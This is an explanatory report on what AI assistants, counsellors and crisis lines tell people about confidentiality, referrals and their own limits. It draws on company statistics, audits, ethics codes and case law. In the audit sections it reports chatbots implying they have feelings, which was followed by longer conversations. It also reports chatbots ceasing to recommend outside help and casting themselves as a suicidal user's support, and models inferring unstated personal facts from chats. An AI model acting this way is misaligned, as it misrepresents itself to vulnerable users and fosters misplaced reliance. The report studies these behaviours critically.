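### Notices about safety interventions

No experiment seems to have tested a notice of that kind. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' panel was about names and numbers, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label was about the chatbot's nature and aims. The UK survey covered the authorities' use of chats as evidence, not a company calling the police on its own initiative. Varadarajan and colleagues asked what a chatbot should do after someone mentions suicide, but not what people thought the company would do, or whether they would have confided less if they had known.

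That leaves untested the main objection to such notices, that they might lead some people to confide in nobody. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a policy analysis of companies' referrals to the police, cites research on how surveillance affects what people look up on Wikipedia and on why patients hide suicidal thoughts at health-care visits. Both are relevant, but a clinician can ask a patient again, whereas a user who decides not to tell an AI something leaves no sign that they were going to.

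## What studies of conversations show

Chat logs record what people typed, while surveys and interviews rely on their memory of it. AI companies hold nearly all of these logs, so the best figures on how often people confide in assistants come from the companies.

### How much use is emotional

People ask for personal guidance in about 6 percent of conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company drew a random sample of 1 million chats from March and April 2026 and filtered out repeat users, which left about 639,000. An AI classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of these, careers 26 percent and relationships 12 percent.

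In 2025, Anthropic searched a sample of about 4.46 million conversations for "affective" ones, which it defined as personal exchanges "motivated by emotional or psychological needs". It found that 2.9 percent were affective, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

Confiding didn't necessarily double in between, because the 2026 definition includes someone who calmly asks whether to take a job but leaves out someone who vents for an hour without asking for advice. It would probably include Joan's chat, since she asked how to get through a meeting. But Anthropic sorted each chat by its most prominent topic, so hers might have been counted under careers.

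Both figures also count conversations, not people. Someone who asks Claude for help with work 49 times and confides in it once is a person who confides, but only 2 percent of her conversations are emotional. That is probably why survey figures are much higher. Moore and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which 24 percent of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use also varied by day, rising from about 35 percent of chats on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, when people turned more to subjects such as emotional support.

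### Suicidal thinking, psychosis and reliance

The main figures on more serious signs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company defined the signs in detail, reviewed the definitions with outside experts, and estimated how often ChatGPT conversations matched them. It called the figures, which date from October 2025, an initial analysis.

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
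|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

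Among a million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1,500 people. The share would be higher over a year, unless the same people showed signs every week. OpenAI's post gives no figure for milder distress, so Joan's sleeplessness and panic attacks wouldn't put her in any of these rows.

### How many flags would be right

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 0.15 percent of users show a sign of suicidal planning in a given week. A detector catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. OpenAI's post doesn't give its software's error rates, so the 90 percent and the 1 percent are invented. Among a million users, the results would look like this:

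| | Show a sign | Show no sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12 percent, would be true cases. The detector wrongly flags just 1 percent of the people who show no sign, but that group is so large that the false alarms would outnumber the true cases by more than seven to one.

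If staff read every flagged chat, 88 percent of the people whose chats they read would have shown no such sign. They would probably include novelists, people grieving for someone who died by suicide, and people like Joan, who may have meant the office when she wrote that she didn't want to be here any more. A reviewer would often notice the mistake before anyone contacted a relative, but only by reading the chat. Even if a policy accurately stated that staff review conversations suggesting a risk of suicide, most of the people whose chats were read would have had no reason to think it applied to them.

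The 12 percent depends heavily on the invented error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the other users instead of 1 percent, about 57 percent of its flags would be right. Moore and colleagues got a higher share of correct flags for suicidal thoughts. They ran an AI model over 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, and two of the researchers read every message it had flagged as suicidal or violent. The two confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones. The team had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, which probably made the model miss more real cases.

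A company trying to prevent deaths has good reason to set a lower threshold for flagging conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. These false positives can also distort estimates of how common the signs are. In the hypothetical example, anyone who counted flags would conclude that 1.1 percent of users were planning suicide, instead of 0.15 percent.

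### What others can infer from a chat

Anyone who obtains a chat, including a reviewer, may learn more from it than the user meant to reveal. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic chats, Claude played the user, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the user's background. GPT-5.4 then read each finished chat separately and gave up to three ranked guesses for each of the 21 facts it found evidence about.

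The model made guesses about nine facts per chat on average, or 43 percent of the total. Its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3 percent of the time. Multiplying these two rates by 43 percent gives the 33 to 41 percent of each profile that the study found recoverable. The higher figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because three guesses always include the right answer when a question has only three possible answers, as the distress score did.

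| Fact about the "user" | Chats with a guess, out of 240 | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health conditions, now or in the past | 234 | 95% |
| Counselling in the past year | 223 | 92% |
| How depressed | 206 | 73% |
| Whether a parent | 117 | 93% |
| Age | 113 | 87% |
| Occupation | 108 | 65% |
| Sexual orientation | 43 | 93% |
| Income relative to the poverty line | 8 | 38% |

Longer chats revealed only slightly more than shorter ones, and "users" in greater distress were no more exposed than the others. In the worst case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 facts from one conversation. They described a 43-year-old married mother with a master's degree who treated patients at a hospital, and who had anxiety and depression but was no longer in counselling.

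People state some personal facts directly and imply others. A woman who writes "my husband" has said that she is married. She can also reveal that she has children by mentioning the school run, or suggest that she has panic disorder by describing a pounding heart on a train. She may not know that she has the disorder, and she has never stated a diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues emphasise the gap between what users say and what a model can deduce, but their figures don't measure it well. They counted a fact as disclosed whenever the model found enough evidence to guess it, so the results don't separate facts that users stated from facts that the model inferred.

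The study's synthetic users also disclosed different things from real people. Roughly nine facts came up in each chat, about the same as in transcripts of real counselling sessions, but real clients revealed their sex and age much more often and how depressed they were much less often. The study therefore probably overstates how much a typical chat exposes about mental health and understates how much it exposes about the person's identity.

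Still, if a notice lists only the data a company collects, Joan might read that the company stores her messages and think of the words she had typed. She wouldn't learn that her messages, taken together, suggest a diagnosis, her approximate age and whether she has a therapist. Nearly a quarter of the model's first guesses were wrong, and people can't correct a conclusion if they don't know that anyone has drawn it. Wang and colleagues tested what a model can infer but didn't investigate whether AI companies build such profiles.

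### What assistants say about their limits

An assistant could make up for a poor notice by explaining its limits during the conversation, but disclaimers seem to have become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that 26.3 percent of answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, compared with 0.97 percent in 2025.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, a more recent audit focused on mental health, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) sent 41 models descriptions of 19 people, most of whom had a mental disorder. They wrote each description in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned, and asked what the model would recommend. Across 35,055 replies, many models answered clinicians much as a consulting colleague would, and gave lay people simpler, more hedged advice. Hedging implies that the assistant has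 limits but doesn't tell people what they are.

Explaining them matters particularly when someone refuses other help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots in September. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion to contact someone else, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start. After a refusal, the chatbots acknowledged their own limits in 35.5 percent of replies on average, and ChatGPT's default model did so in 19.8 percent. In four of the five product lines that the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version did this less often:

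| Product line | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (5 and 5.5) | 13.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet (5 and 5.5) | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT Sol (5.6 and 6) | 26.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT Luna (5.6 and 6) | 40.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemini Flash (3.7 and 3.8) | 90.2% | 93.9% |

The design of the test may explain part of the gap between products. The refusals ended as soon as a chatbot stopped recommending outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, so its figure is based on about one reply per conversation, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually received all ten refusals. The percentages also leave out each chatbot's first reply, where it may have mentioned its limits.

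An assistant that is frank about its limits does not necessarily provide good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 2 percent of its replies to refusals, while Opus 5.5 asked every time.

Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When one simulated user declined a crisis line, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked whether the user was safe. Many people would find that comforting, but a user could easily take it to mean that someone was watching over them.

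Both audits tested the models through programming interfaces, without the extra instructions and safety software that a consumer app may add. So ChatGPT or Claude may mention its limits more often or less often in the app Joan uses than in the audits.

### Claims about feelings, secrecy and qualifications

In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient or had feelings. One chatbot wrote, "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul". Conversations tended to continue more than 50 percent longer after such messages. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have prompted them.

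These figures don't apply to ordinary users. All 19 people had shown signs of delusional thinking, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. But the logs show that a general assistant can repeatedly make such claims to someone who is likely to believe them.

None of these studies reports how often assistants promise confidentiality or claim professional credentials. Moore and colleagues labelled messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, including by making commitments it couldn't keep. That label might cover promises of secrecy, but they don't report those separately. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which models took on more professional roles as long mental-health conversations went on, though this is not quite the same as claiming a licence. The best evidence on confidentiality is what users reported in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. Researchers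 could collect better evidence fairly easily by asking each assistant, early and late in a long conversation, whether it will keep a secret.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic says that Claude "appropriately acknowledges its limits" in high-stakes conversations about subjects such as health and law, but doesn't say how often. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on such company reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

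According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use in spring 2026, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and totals. They were free to publish findings that Anthropic didn't like. The studies covered work, productivity and how people feel while using Claude, but did not set out to measure suicidal thinking or psychosis.

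The researchers couldn't read any of the conversations, so they couldn't directly check Claude's answers. Anthropic withheld the results of one question because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers require Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. The rule against reading chats benefits users who confide in Claude, but it also makes Claude's mistakes about them harder to find.

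Researchers can read public transcripts in full, but these are not typical. The largest collection, WildChat, contains just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Anthropic found that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and that some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories for Claude's conversations. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, covers 52 models and continues into 2025, but has only 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people. All of them agreed to share their chats, and people are presumably less willing to share conversations like Joan's.

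## What counsellors must tell clients, and how well that works

The profession's rules require American counsellors to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of counselling. These rules are the obvious standard to compare AI assistants with. But researchers have rarely tested whether clients understand what they are told, and much of clients' protection comes from laws and licensing boards, which work whether or not clients understand them.

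### What the codes require

The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) requires counsellors to review their own and each client's rights and responsibilities with the client, in writing and aloud. They must explain the purposes, techniques, risks and limitations of the service, their qualifications, the fees, the role of technology and what clients may know about their records. They must also explain the limits of confidentiality at the start and "throughout the counseling process". If a client struggles with the language, the counsellor should provide an interpreter or other help.

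Some of the code's narrower rules fit Joan's situation well. A counsellor who switches from evaluating a client to treating her must get new consent and explain that the client can refuse the change. Counsellors need the client's permission to record a session, and trainees need it before a supervisor or fellow student reads a transcript. A counsellor who has to disclose something confidential should tell the client beforehand where possible, and reveal only what is essential.

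Online counselling adds topics to disclose, including how quickly the counsellor will reply, what to do in an emergency when the counsellor is away, who else might see the messages and how long the records are kept. Counsellors also have to check that clients understand what the technology is for and how it works, and follow up to correct misconceptions.

A 2026 draft revision of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* would make emergency plans part of every client's consent, add subpoenas and court orders to the stated limits of confidentiality, and require counsellors to tell clients if they use AI to keep records. The certification board NBCC (2026) reported in January that separate guidelines would cover AI in more detail, and that the association hoped to adopt the new code at its autumn board meeting. The association later took the draft down to review comments,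 and promised a final version in the autumn on its *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) web page. In late November the association's *Press Release* (2026) page listed no announcement of a new code, so the 2014 code still seems to be in force.

Psychologists have a similar code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Standard 10.01 requires them to explain the nature and likely course of therapy, fees, the involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality as early as feasible, and to let clients ask questions. Standard 4.02 applies to any professional or scientific relationship, not only therapy. It requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality and the foreseeable uses of the information their work produces, normally at the outset and again when circumstances change. A task force was still revising the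 code in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

The Psychotherapy and Counselling Federation of Australia recommends explicit consent in its code, because clients who consent only implicitly may misunderstand what they have agreed to. Continuing to message a chatbot is a very implicit form of consent. Lamont-Mills, Christensen and Moses (2018) point out in *Confidentiality and informed consent in counselling and psychotherapy* that the Australian code also requires therapists to satisfy themselves that a client understands, but doesn't explain how to do this.

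### The law behind the promise

A counsellor can break the American code without breaking the law, as stated in the code. Other rules give clients legal protection, but some also limit that protection.

The best-known protection in US federal courts is the privilege the Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond*. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, shot and killed a man in 1991 and afterwards had about fifty sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. The man's family sued and demanded the social worker's notes, which the social worker and Redmond refused to hand over. The judge told the jury it could assume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and the family won $545,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and in 1996 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

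The majority reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that the mere possibility of exposure could prevent it from working. It also refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case, because clients would then not know, when they spoke, whether their words were protected. In dissent, Justice Scalia doubted that fear of a future lawsuit puts many people off therapy. He also pointed out that people had long taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, though no legal privilege covered those conversations.

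In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. Some states have since imposed a similar duty, while others only allow therapists to warn.

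Every US state also requires certain professionals to report suspected child abuse. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* (2026) sorts reporting rules elsewhere on a range from strict duties to considerable discretion. Most therapists in the United States need a state licence, which a licensing board can suspend or revoke.

Someone who expects an AI assistant to follow these rules would expect too much disclosure in some cases and too little in others. The American counselling code allows a counsellor to break confidentiality to protect the client or "identified others". OpenAI's published criteria for police reports leave out suicide but don't require a named target, so the company might report a violent remark that a counsellor would have no grounds to disclose.

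### Whether clients understand what they hear

Lamont-Mills and her colleagues searched for studies published between January 2007 and May 2017 on how therapists obtain consent and what clients understand about it. They found no study that had set out to test clients' understanding. Their review covers the seven studies that contained at least one relevant result.

The largest study surveyed 1,274 therapy clients in China. About 30 percent said their therapist had discussed the risks of therapy, and 54 percent had received information about its cost. Another study, of American psychologists' consent forms, rated 94 percent of the forms it examined "difficult" to read. It found that 82 percent required a twelfth-grade reading level, when the average American adult read at about a ninth-grade level. Readability formulas are crude, and a therapist can explain a difficult form well, but a client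 who signs one without that help isn't much better informed than a user who clicks "agree".

Two of the studies found that most adolescents were unfamiliar with the rules on confidentiality or didn't know what it meant in counselling. But fewer than one in ten had ever seen a counsellor, so these results reflect what people expect beforehand more than how well counsellors explain confidentiality. In a third study, of 24 therapists in Swiss prisons, some believed that their clients did not fully understand confidentiality and raised it again when they had to pass information on.

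A spoken explanation isn't always enough either. Lamont-Mills and Christensen had earlier analysed a recording of a real consultation in which a psychologist explained the limits of confidentiality. She met her ethical obligation, but she spoke in a way that made it hard for the client to ask questions, and by the end it was unclear what the client had agreed to. This was only one session, and the review recommends recording many more.

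Therapists also disagree about how far consent applies to their work. *Informed Consent for Psychotherapy*, a 2003 survey of 231 psychotherapists, found that psychiatrists viewed informed consent less favourably than other therapists did (p = 0.005), especially written consent (p < 0.001). Interpersonal therapists, who concentrate on a patient's current relationships, were more favourable than psychodynamic therapists, who look for unconscious conflicts. The p-values show that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the differences are.

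Even patients already in therapy can have a vague understanding of confidentiality. McGuire and Blau (1985) found in *The Adult Clients Conception Of Confidentiality In The Therapeutic Relationship* that patients generally couldn't distinguish privacy as an ethical duty from privacy as a legal right. Appelbaum, Kapen and colleagues interviewed 58 psychiatric outpatients in Pittsburgh for *Confidentiality* (1984). Only 28 percent knew of any rules on releasing their information, but 80 percent of the others believed that some existed. Only 10 percent had ever worried that their therapist might talk about them without permission.

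The patients who guessed were right because Pennsylvania had strict rules, but some of the chatbot users Kwesi and colleagues interviewed made much the same guess about HIPAA and were wrong. Therapy clients can often get by with a poor understanding of confidentiality because the law protects them. People who confide in an AI assistant have much less legal protection, so they need to understand more than therapy clients do, but they usually get less help.

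### Whether stating the limits makes people say less

One reason not to explain the limits of confidentiality is that people may then hold back. Nowell and Spruill (1993), in *IF ITS NOT ABSOLUTELY CONFIDENTIAL, WILL INFORMATION BE DISCLOSED*, tested this by giving people different descriptions of confidentiality in therapy. Those who read that it was absolute said they would confide more than those who read about any limits. But people who read a detailed account of the limits said they were no less willing to confide than people who read a brief one.

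People's willingness to confide seems to depend more on the limits themselves than on the length of the explanation. In *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients' Willingness to Self-Disclose*, Kremer and Gesten (1998) studied US managed care, in which insurers oversee treatment and require therapists to report on it. They gave clients and potential clients one of three descriptions: the usual limits of confidentiality, those limits with reasons for accepting them, or what a managed-care company typically wants to know. Both groups were less willing to confide under managed care than under the usual limits.

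The usual exceptions to confidentiality in therapy are for emergencies and court orders, whereas an insurer reads reports routinely. An AI company that trains on chats and has staff review some of them is closer to the insurer. An honest notice about this might therefore discourage people from confiding more than a therapist's standard warning does.

Earlier studies, which Appelbaum and colleagues review, point the same way but vary a lot:

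| Who took part | What the study found |
|---|---|
| 108 members of the public, 1962 | 42 percent would be less open with a psychiatrist whom a court could force to testify |
| 121 adult-education students | They would not think about confidentiality unless warned it might be missing, and would then say much less about sensitive subjects |
| 76 psychiatric patients in New Jersey | 22 percent had put off seeking therapy for fear that something would get out; 9 percent knew of a psychiatrist who had actually passed something on |
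| 79 patients of private psychiatrists | 54 percent were concerned about confidentiality when they began, but only 28 percent asked about it |

Most of these people were describing what they would do, and many were imagining therapy they had never had. *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure*, an experiment with young adolescents, found that promising confidentiality affected what participants actually revealed. Most of the adolescents assumed the conversation was confidential unless told otherwise.

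That assumption complicates the case against warnings. If people say more because they wrongly believe that nobody else will find out, some of what they withhold after a warning is information they would not have given knowingly. A warning can still do harm, because somebody who says nothing about wanting to die may get no help.

Patients often want to hear about the exceptions to confidentiality. The young psychiatric patients in *A Matter of Trust* (2024) understood that a therapist might have to speak up if someone was in danger, but they wanted to know this beforehand. Most of those whose therapists had broken confidentiality found out by chance, for instance when a parent mentioned something they had told only the therapist. Some patients become reluctant to confide after such an experience. In *Court-Mandated Patients' Perspectives on the Psychotherapist's Dual Loyalty Conflict*, patients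 described openness about what their therapist would report as key to trust. They couldn't easily leave therapy, so they may have valued candour more than voluntary clients would.

Patients also cared who would be told. Among Appelbaum and colleagues' outpatients, 76 percent objected to their employer finding out, 43 percent to a court, 39 percent to their family and only 5 percent to another therapist their own had consulted. Tran and colleagues' ChatGPT users showed no such pattern, but they were rating short stories, while the outpatients were talking about people who could fire them or take their children away. The outpatients' answers are probably a better guide to what Joan would want to know.

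### Counselling and assistants compared

The middle column of this table describes what the 2014 American code requires, though some counsellors don't meet those requirements. Where companies differ, the right-hand column describes ChatGPT.

| | Counsellor | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| When the explanation comes | At the start, and again throughout | At sign-up, mostly in linked documents |
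| Checks on understanding | Clear language, help where needed and, online, follow-up to correct mistakes | None beyond accepting the terms |
| Other readers | The client learns who is on any treatment team and what they see | Staff or contractors may read a chat, and the user generally can't find out |
| Warning before an outsider hears | Where possible | Before an alert to a trusted contact, but OpenAI describes none before a police report |
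| Who is accountable | A person whose name and qualifications the client knows | A company |
| After a breach | A complaint to a professional body or licensing board, or a lawsuit | A complaint to the company, or whatever consumer and privacy law allows |

Clients do use the remedies available to them in counselling, at least for breaches they notice. Lamont-Mills and colleagues cite figures showing that confidentiality accounted for 12.7 percent of complaints about Australian psychologists in 2015–16, and informed consent for 0.2 percent. This is probably because people complain when a secret gets out but seldom realise that their therapist should have explained something and didn't, though psychologists may simply be very good at obtaining consent.

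Many patients wouldn't start with a formal complaint. Of the outpatients who said they might act if a therapist talked about them without permission, a third would raise it with the therapist. A good therapist can apologise, explain the decision and sometimes repair the relationship. ChatGPT could respond sympathetically to the same complaint from Joan, but it didn't make the decision and can't reverse it.

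How a counsellor or company asks for permission also affects whether people give it. Appelbaum and colleagues describe a study of 1,620 patients at a community mental health centre, where staff wanted to send information about patients to state agencies. Every patient who was simply asked for permission gave it. When staff explicitly told 363 patients that they could refuse, 65 percent did. A sign-up screen whose only useful button is "agree" is much closer to the first request than to the second, so near-universal acceptance of a company's terms is poor evidence that users don't mind them.

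Counsellors and chatbots also behave differently when someone turns down other help. Counsellors who aren't competent to help a client should suggest a referral, and if the client declines, the code tells them to end the relationship. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, several chatbots instead stopped recommending outside help and presented themselves as the user's support. A person thinking about suicide may not be better off if the chatbot ends the conversation, and the same code forbids counsellors to abandon clients. But counsellors can't quietly substitute themselves for a service they aren't qualified to provide.

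### The objection that an assistant provides no treatment

AI companies could argue that these rules don't apply to them. The counselling code defines counselling as a professional relationship, and Joan has no such relationship with ChatGPT. Nobody has diagnosed her or drawn up a plan. Self-help writers don't obtain informed consent, and neither do the friends and bartenders in Scalia's dissent.

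This is a good answer for much of what a counsellor explains. An assistant that offers no course of treatment has no treatment plan to discuss and no techniques for Joan to agree to. If it recited a therapist's consent form, she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that she was in therapy.

The answer is much weaker for confidentiality, because the reason to tell people who will hear what they say applies whether or not the listener is treating them. Therapists in the Swiss prison study sometimes examined a prisoner to give a court their expert opinion, which isn't treatment. Every therapist in the study explained the limits of confidentiality at the first such meeting. When a prisoner came for therapy voluntarily, some therapists put the discussion off or skipped it. They were most careful when they were offering no treatment, presumably because a prisoner who mistook the interview for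 therapy could badly damage his own case.

Under a similar rule in the American code, counsellors who give advice through the media or "technology-based applications" must take reasonable precautions so that the audience isn't encouraged to infer a professional relationship. The rule addresses the false impression that advice can create even when the adviser never claims to be treating anyone, but it doesn't require consent.

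These codes don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, and a professional who examines prisoners has accepted duties that a software company has not. Still, the companies already do some of what therapists do when a patient seems dangerous, including judging how serious a threat is and calling the police. It would be odd for them to do this without also giving users the warning that therapists must give patients.

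Some users could hear that warning from a therapist, since many of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already in treatment. Gavazzi (2026), in *Ethics and Psychology*, summarises an article in which the psychologist G. Im urges colleagues to look out for clients who use AI this way and to help them understand its risks before something goes wrong. A psychologist who already has to explain the limits of confidentiality could add a sentence about ChatGPT, but that wouldn't help Joan, who hasn't told anyone else about the train.

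## What crisis lines and peer supporters tell the people who contact them

AI assistants are in some ways more like crisis lines than like counselling. People can contact a crisis line for free, at any hour, without an appointment and often without giving a name. The person who answers may be a trained volunteer instead of a therapist. Crisis lines have also argued for decades about whether to send help to someone who hasn't agreed to it, a question AI companies have only recently faced.

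The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the largest American service, is a network of more than 200 independent centres. It received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and March 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows and the Mental Health* (2026). People don't have to be suicidal to use it, so Joan could have called about her panic attacks.

### How 988 decides to send help

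Every centre must follow 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), and an accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines its terms. Together they set out this procedure:

1. The counsellor asks everyone, in some form, whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages.
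2. If someone has had such thoughts, the counsellor assesses how much they want to die, whether they intend to act, whether they are able to, and what might protect them.
3. If the person is at imminent risk, the counsellor tries to agree on a way to keep them safe, starting with the least invasive option. Imminent risk means that without action the person will probably kill or seriously harm themselves very soon.
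4. If that fails, or if a suicide attempt is already under way, the counsellor requests emergency services with or without the person's consent.
5. The centre checks that the responders reached the person. A supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now 988, called the third step in its 2010 *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* "active engagement" and the fourth "active rescue". The policy that replaced it in December 2022 dropped the term "active rescue". A former crisis line director told Mad in America, a site critical of mainstream psychiatry, that little had changed in practice.

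The first step would have helped Joan, because software that scans her messages has to infer what she means without asking her. When she typed that she didn't want to be here any more, a 988 counsellor would have had to ask whether she was thinking about suicide, and she could have explained that she meant the office.

The supervisor's review is also stricter than any review the AI companies have described. The form covers whether staff tried to get consent, exhausted every other option, and looked into whether the person had a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document stating how someone wants to be treated in a future crisis.

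### What 988 tells people

In a statement updated in August 2026, 988 Lifeline explains that "confidential" doesn't mean "anonymous". Counsellors take notes, and the statement tells people to assume that the notes may include anything they say. Centres keep records for at least three years. They may use identifiable information to arrange further care, investigate a death or respond to a court order, and in some states to bill insurers. For other purposes they need informed consent, unless the law requires disclosure or somebody is at imminent risk of harm.

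The 988 Lifeline terms of service state that the service isn't a healthcare provider and that contacting it doesn't create a legally confidential relationship. The Lifeline reserves the right to give identifying details to the authorities at its "sole discretion", for example if someone's life is in danger. The terms also warn that a person may receive a bill for an ambulance or a hospital stay.

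People who text or chat must accept these terms every time. This is better timed than a sign-up screen, because they have something to confide when they accept. But Leigh, Latty and colleagues point out in *The Problem with 988* that chat users can tick the acceptance box without opening the terms, and that counsellors don't have to mention that they might share someone's details to trace them. The terms also apply to phone calls, but don't describe any step at which callers accept them.

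Callers may also misjudge how easily someone could find them. Since September 2024 the Lifeline has generally routed calls by the caller's approximate location, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a federal audit. Counsellors can't see a caller's exact location, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to find it.

Missouri 988's *Crisis Services Policy* covers the essentials in a few sentences. The service will see your phone number if you call or text, and your IP address if you chat. If its staff believe you are at imminent risk, they may notify emergency services or the police. The wording is easy to understand, but a person in crisis may never open the policy.

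### How often 988 sends emergency services

The most detailed official figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024). Drapeau was research director at Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers the network. His largest dataset covers October 2019 to September 2023, so much of it predates the 988 number.

| Outcome | Calls | Share of calls answered |
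|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 0.9% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% |
| Emergency services sent, but nobody found; consent not recorded | 5,578 | 0.3% |
| All calls answered | 1,968,317 | 100% |

Active rescue therefore occurred in between 0.8 and 1.1 percent of calls, depending on how many people in the third row had agreed. If the lower rate has held since 988 launched, about 130,000 of the 15.8 million calls would have involved active rescue.

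988 Lifeline's FAQ page says that emergency services are involved in less than 2 percent of calls, and that the caller consents in over half of those cases. The first figure fits this table, but the second holds only if you exclude people responders couldn't find. If you include them, only 43 percent of dispatches definitely had consent. In Drapeau's separate figures for the national backup centres, the share is higher, at 52 percent.

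These data have serious weaknesses. Only some centres reported, and they didn't all count the same way. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5 percent of calls and another on 8.5 percent. Different callers may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that what happens to a person can depend on which centre answers.

Leigh and colleagues think the true rate is probably far higher than 2 percent. They cite a 2022 study of state crisis systems in which centres sent the police on an average of 3.6 percent of calls. However, a few states with high rates raised that average, and the state median was 2.0 percent. The study also included centres outside the 988 network, so it is weak evidence that the Lifeline's figure is wrong.

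Their complaint about secrecy is more convincing. They asked the federal government for data in 2022 and 2023, and the reply in July 2024 contained nothing about emergency interventions. Drapeau himself told CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* that "we haven't been this transparent in the past". Still, someone deciding whether to call 988 can now find a rough rate of emergency interventions, whereas OpenAI publishes a count of police referrals without saying how many conversations it reviewed.

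### Lines that leave the decision to the caller

Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support line whose operators are all transgender, doesn't send emergency services to suicidal callers unless they ask. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists two other situations in which it will contact the authorities: a credible threat to a third party, and suspected child abuse that the law requires it to report. Operators can therefore generally answer no to one of their callers' most common questions, "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?"

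Trans Lifeline argues that active rescue can increase the risk of suicide among the people it serves, because police may mistreat a trans caller, a visit may reveal a teenager's identity to a hostile family, and someone may lose their home over a hospital bill. In 2015 it surveyed about 800 trans people, about 70 percent of whom had never called a suicide hotline. More than half of that group said they would feel unsafe calling one in a crisis. Trans Lifeline also says its approach works better for its callers, but gives no outcome data to support this.

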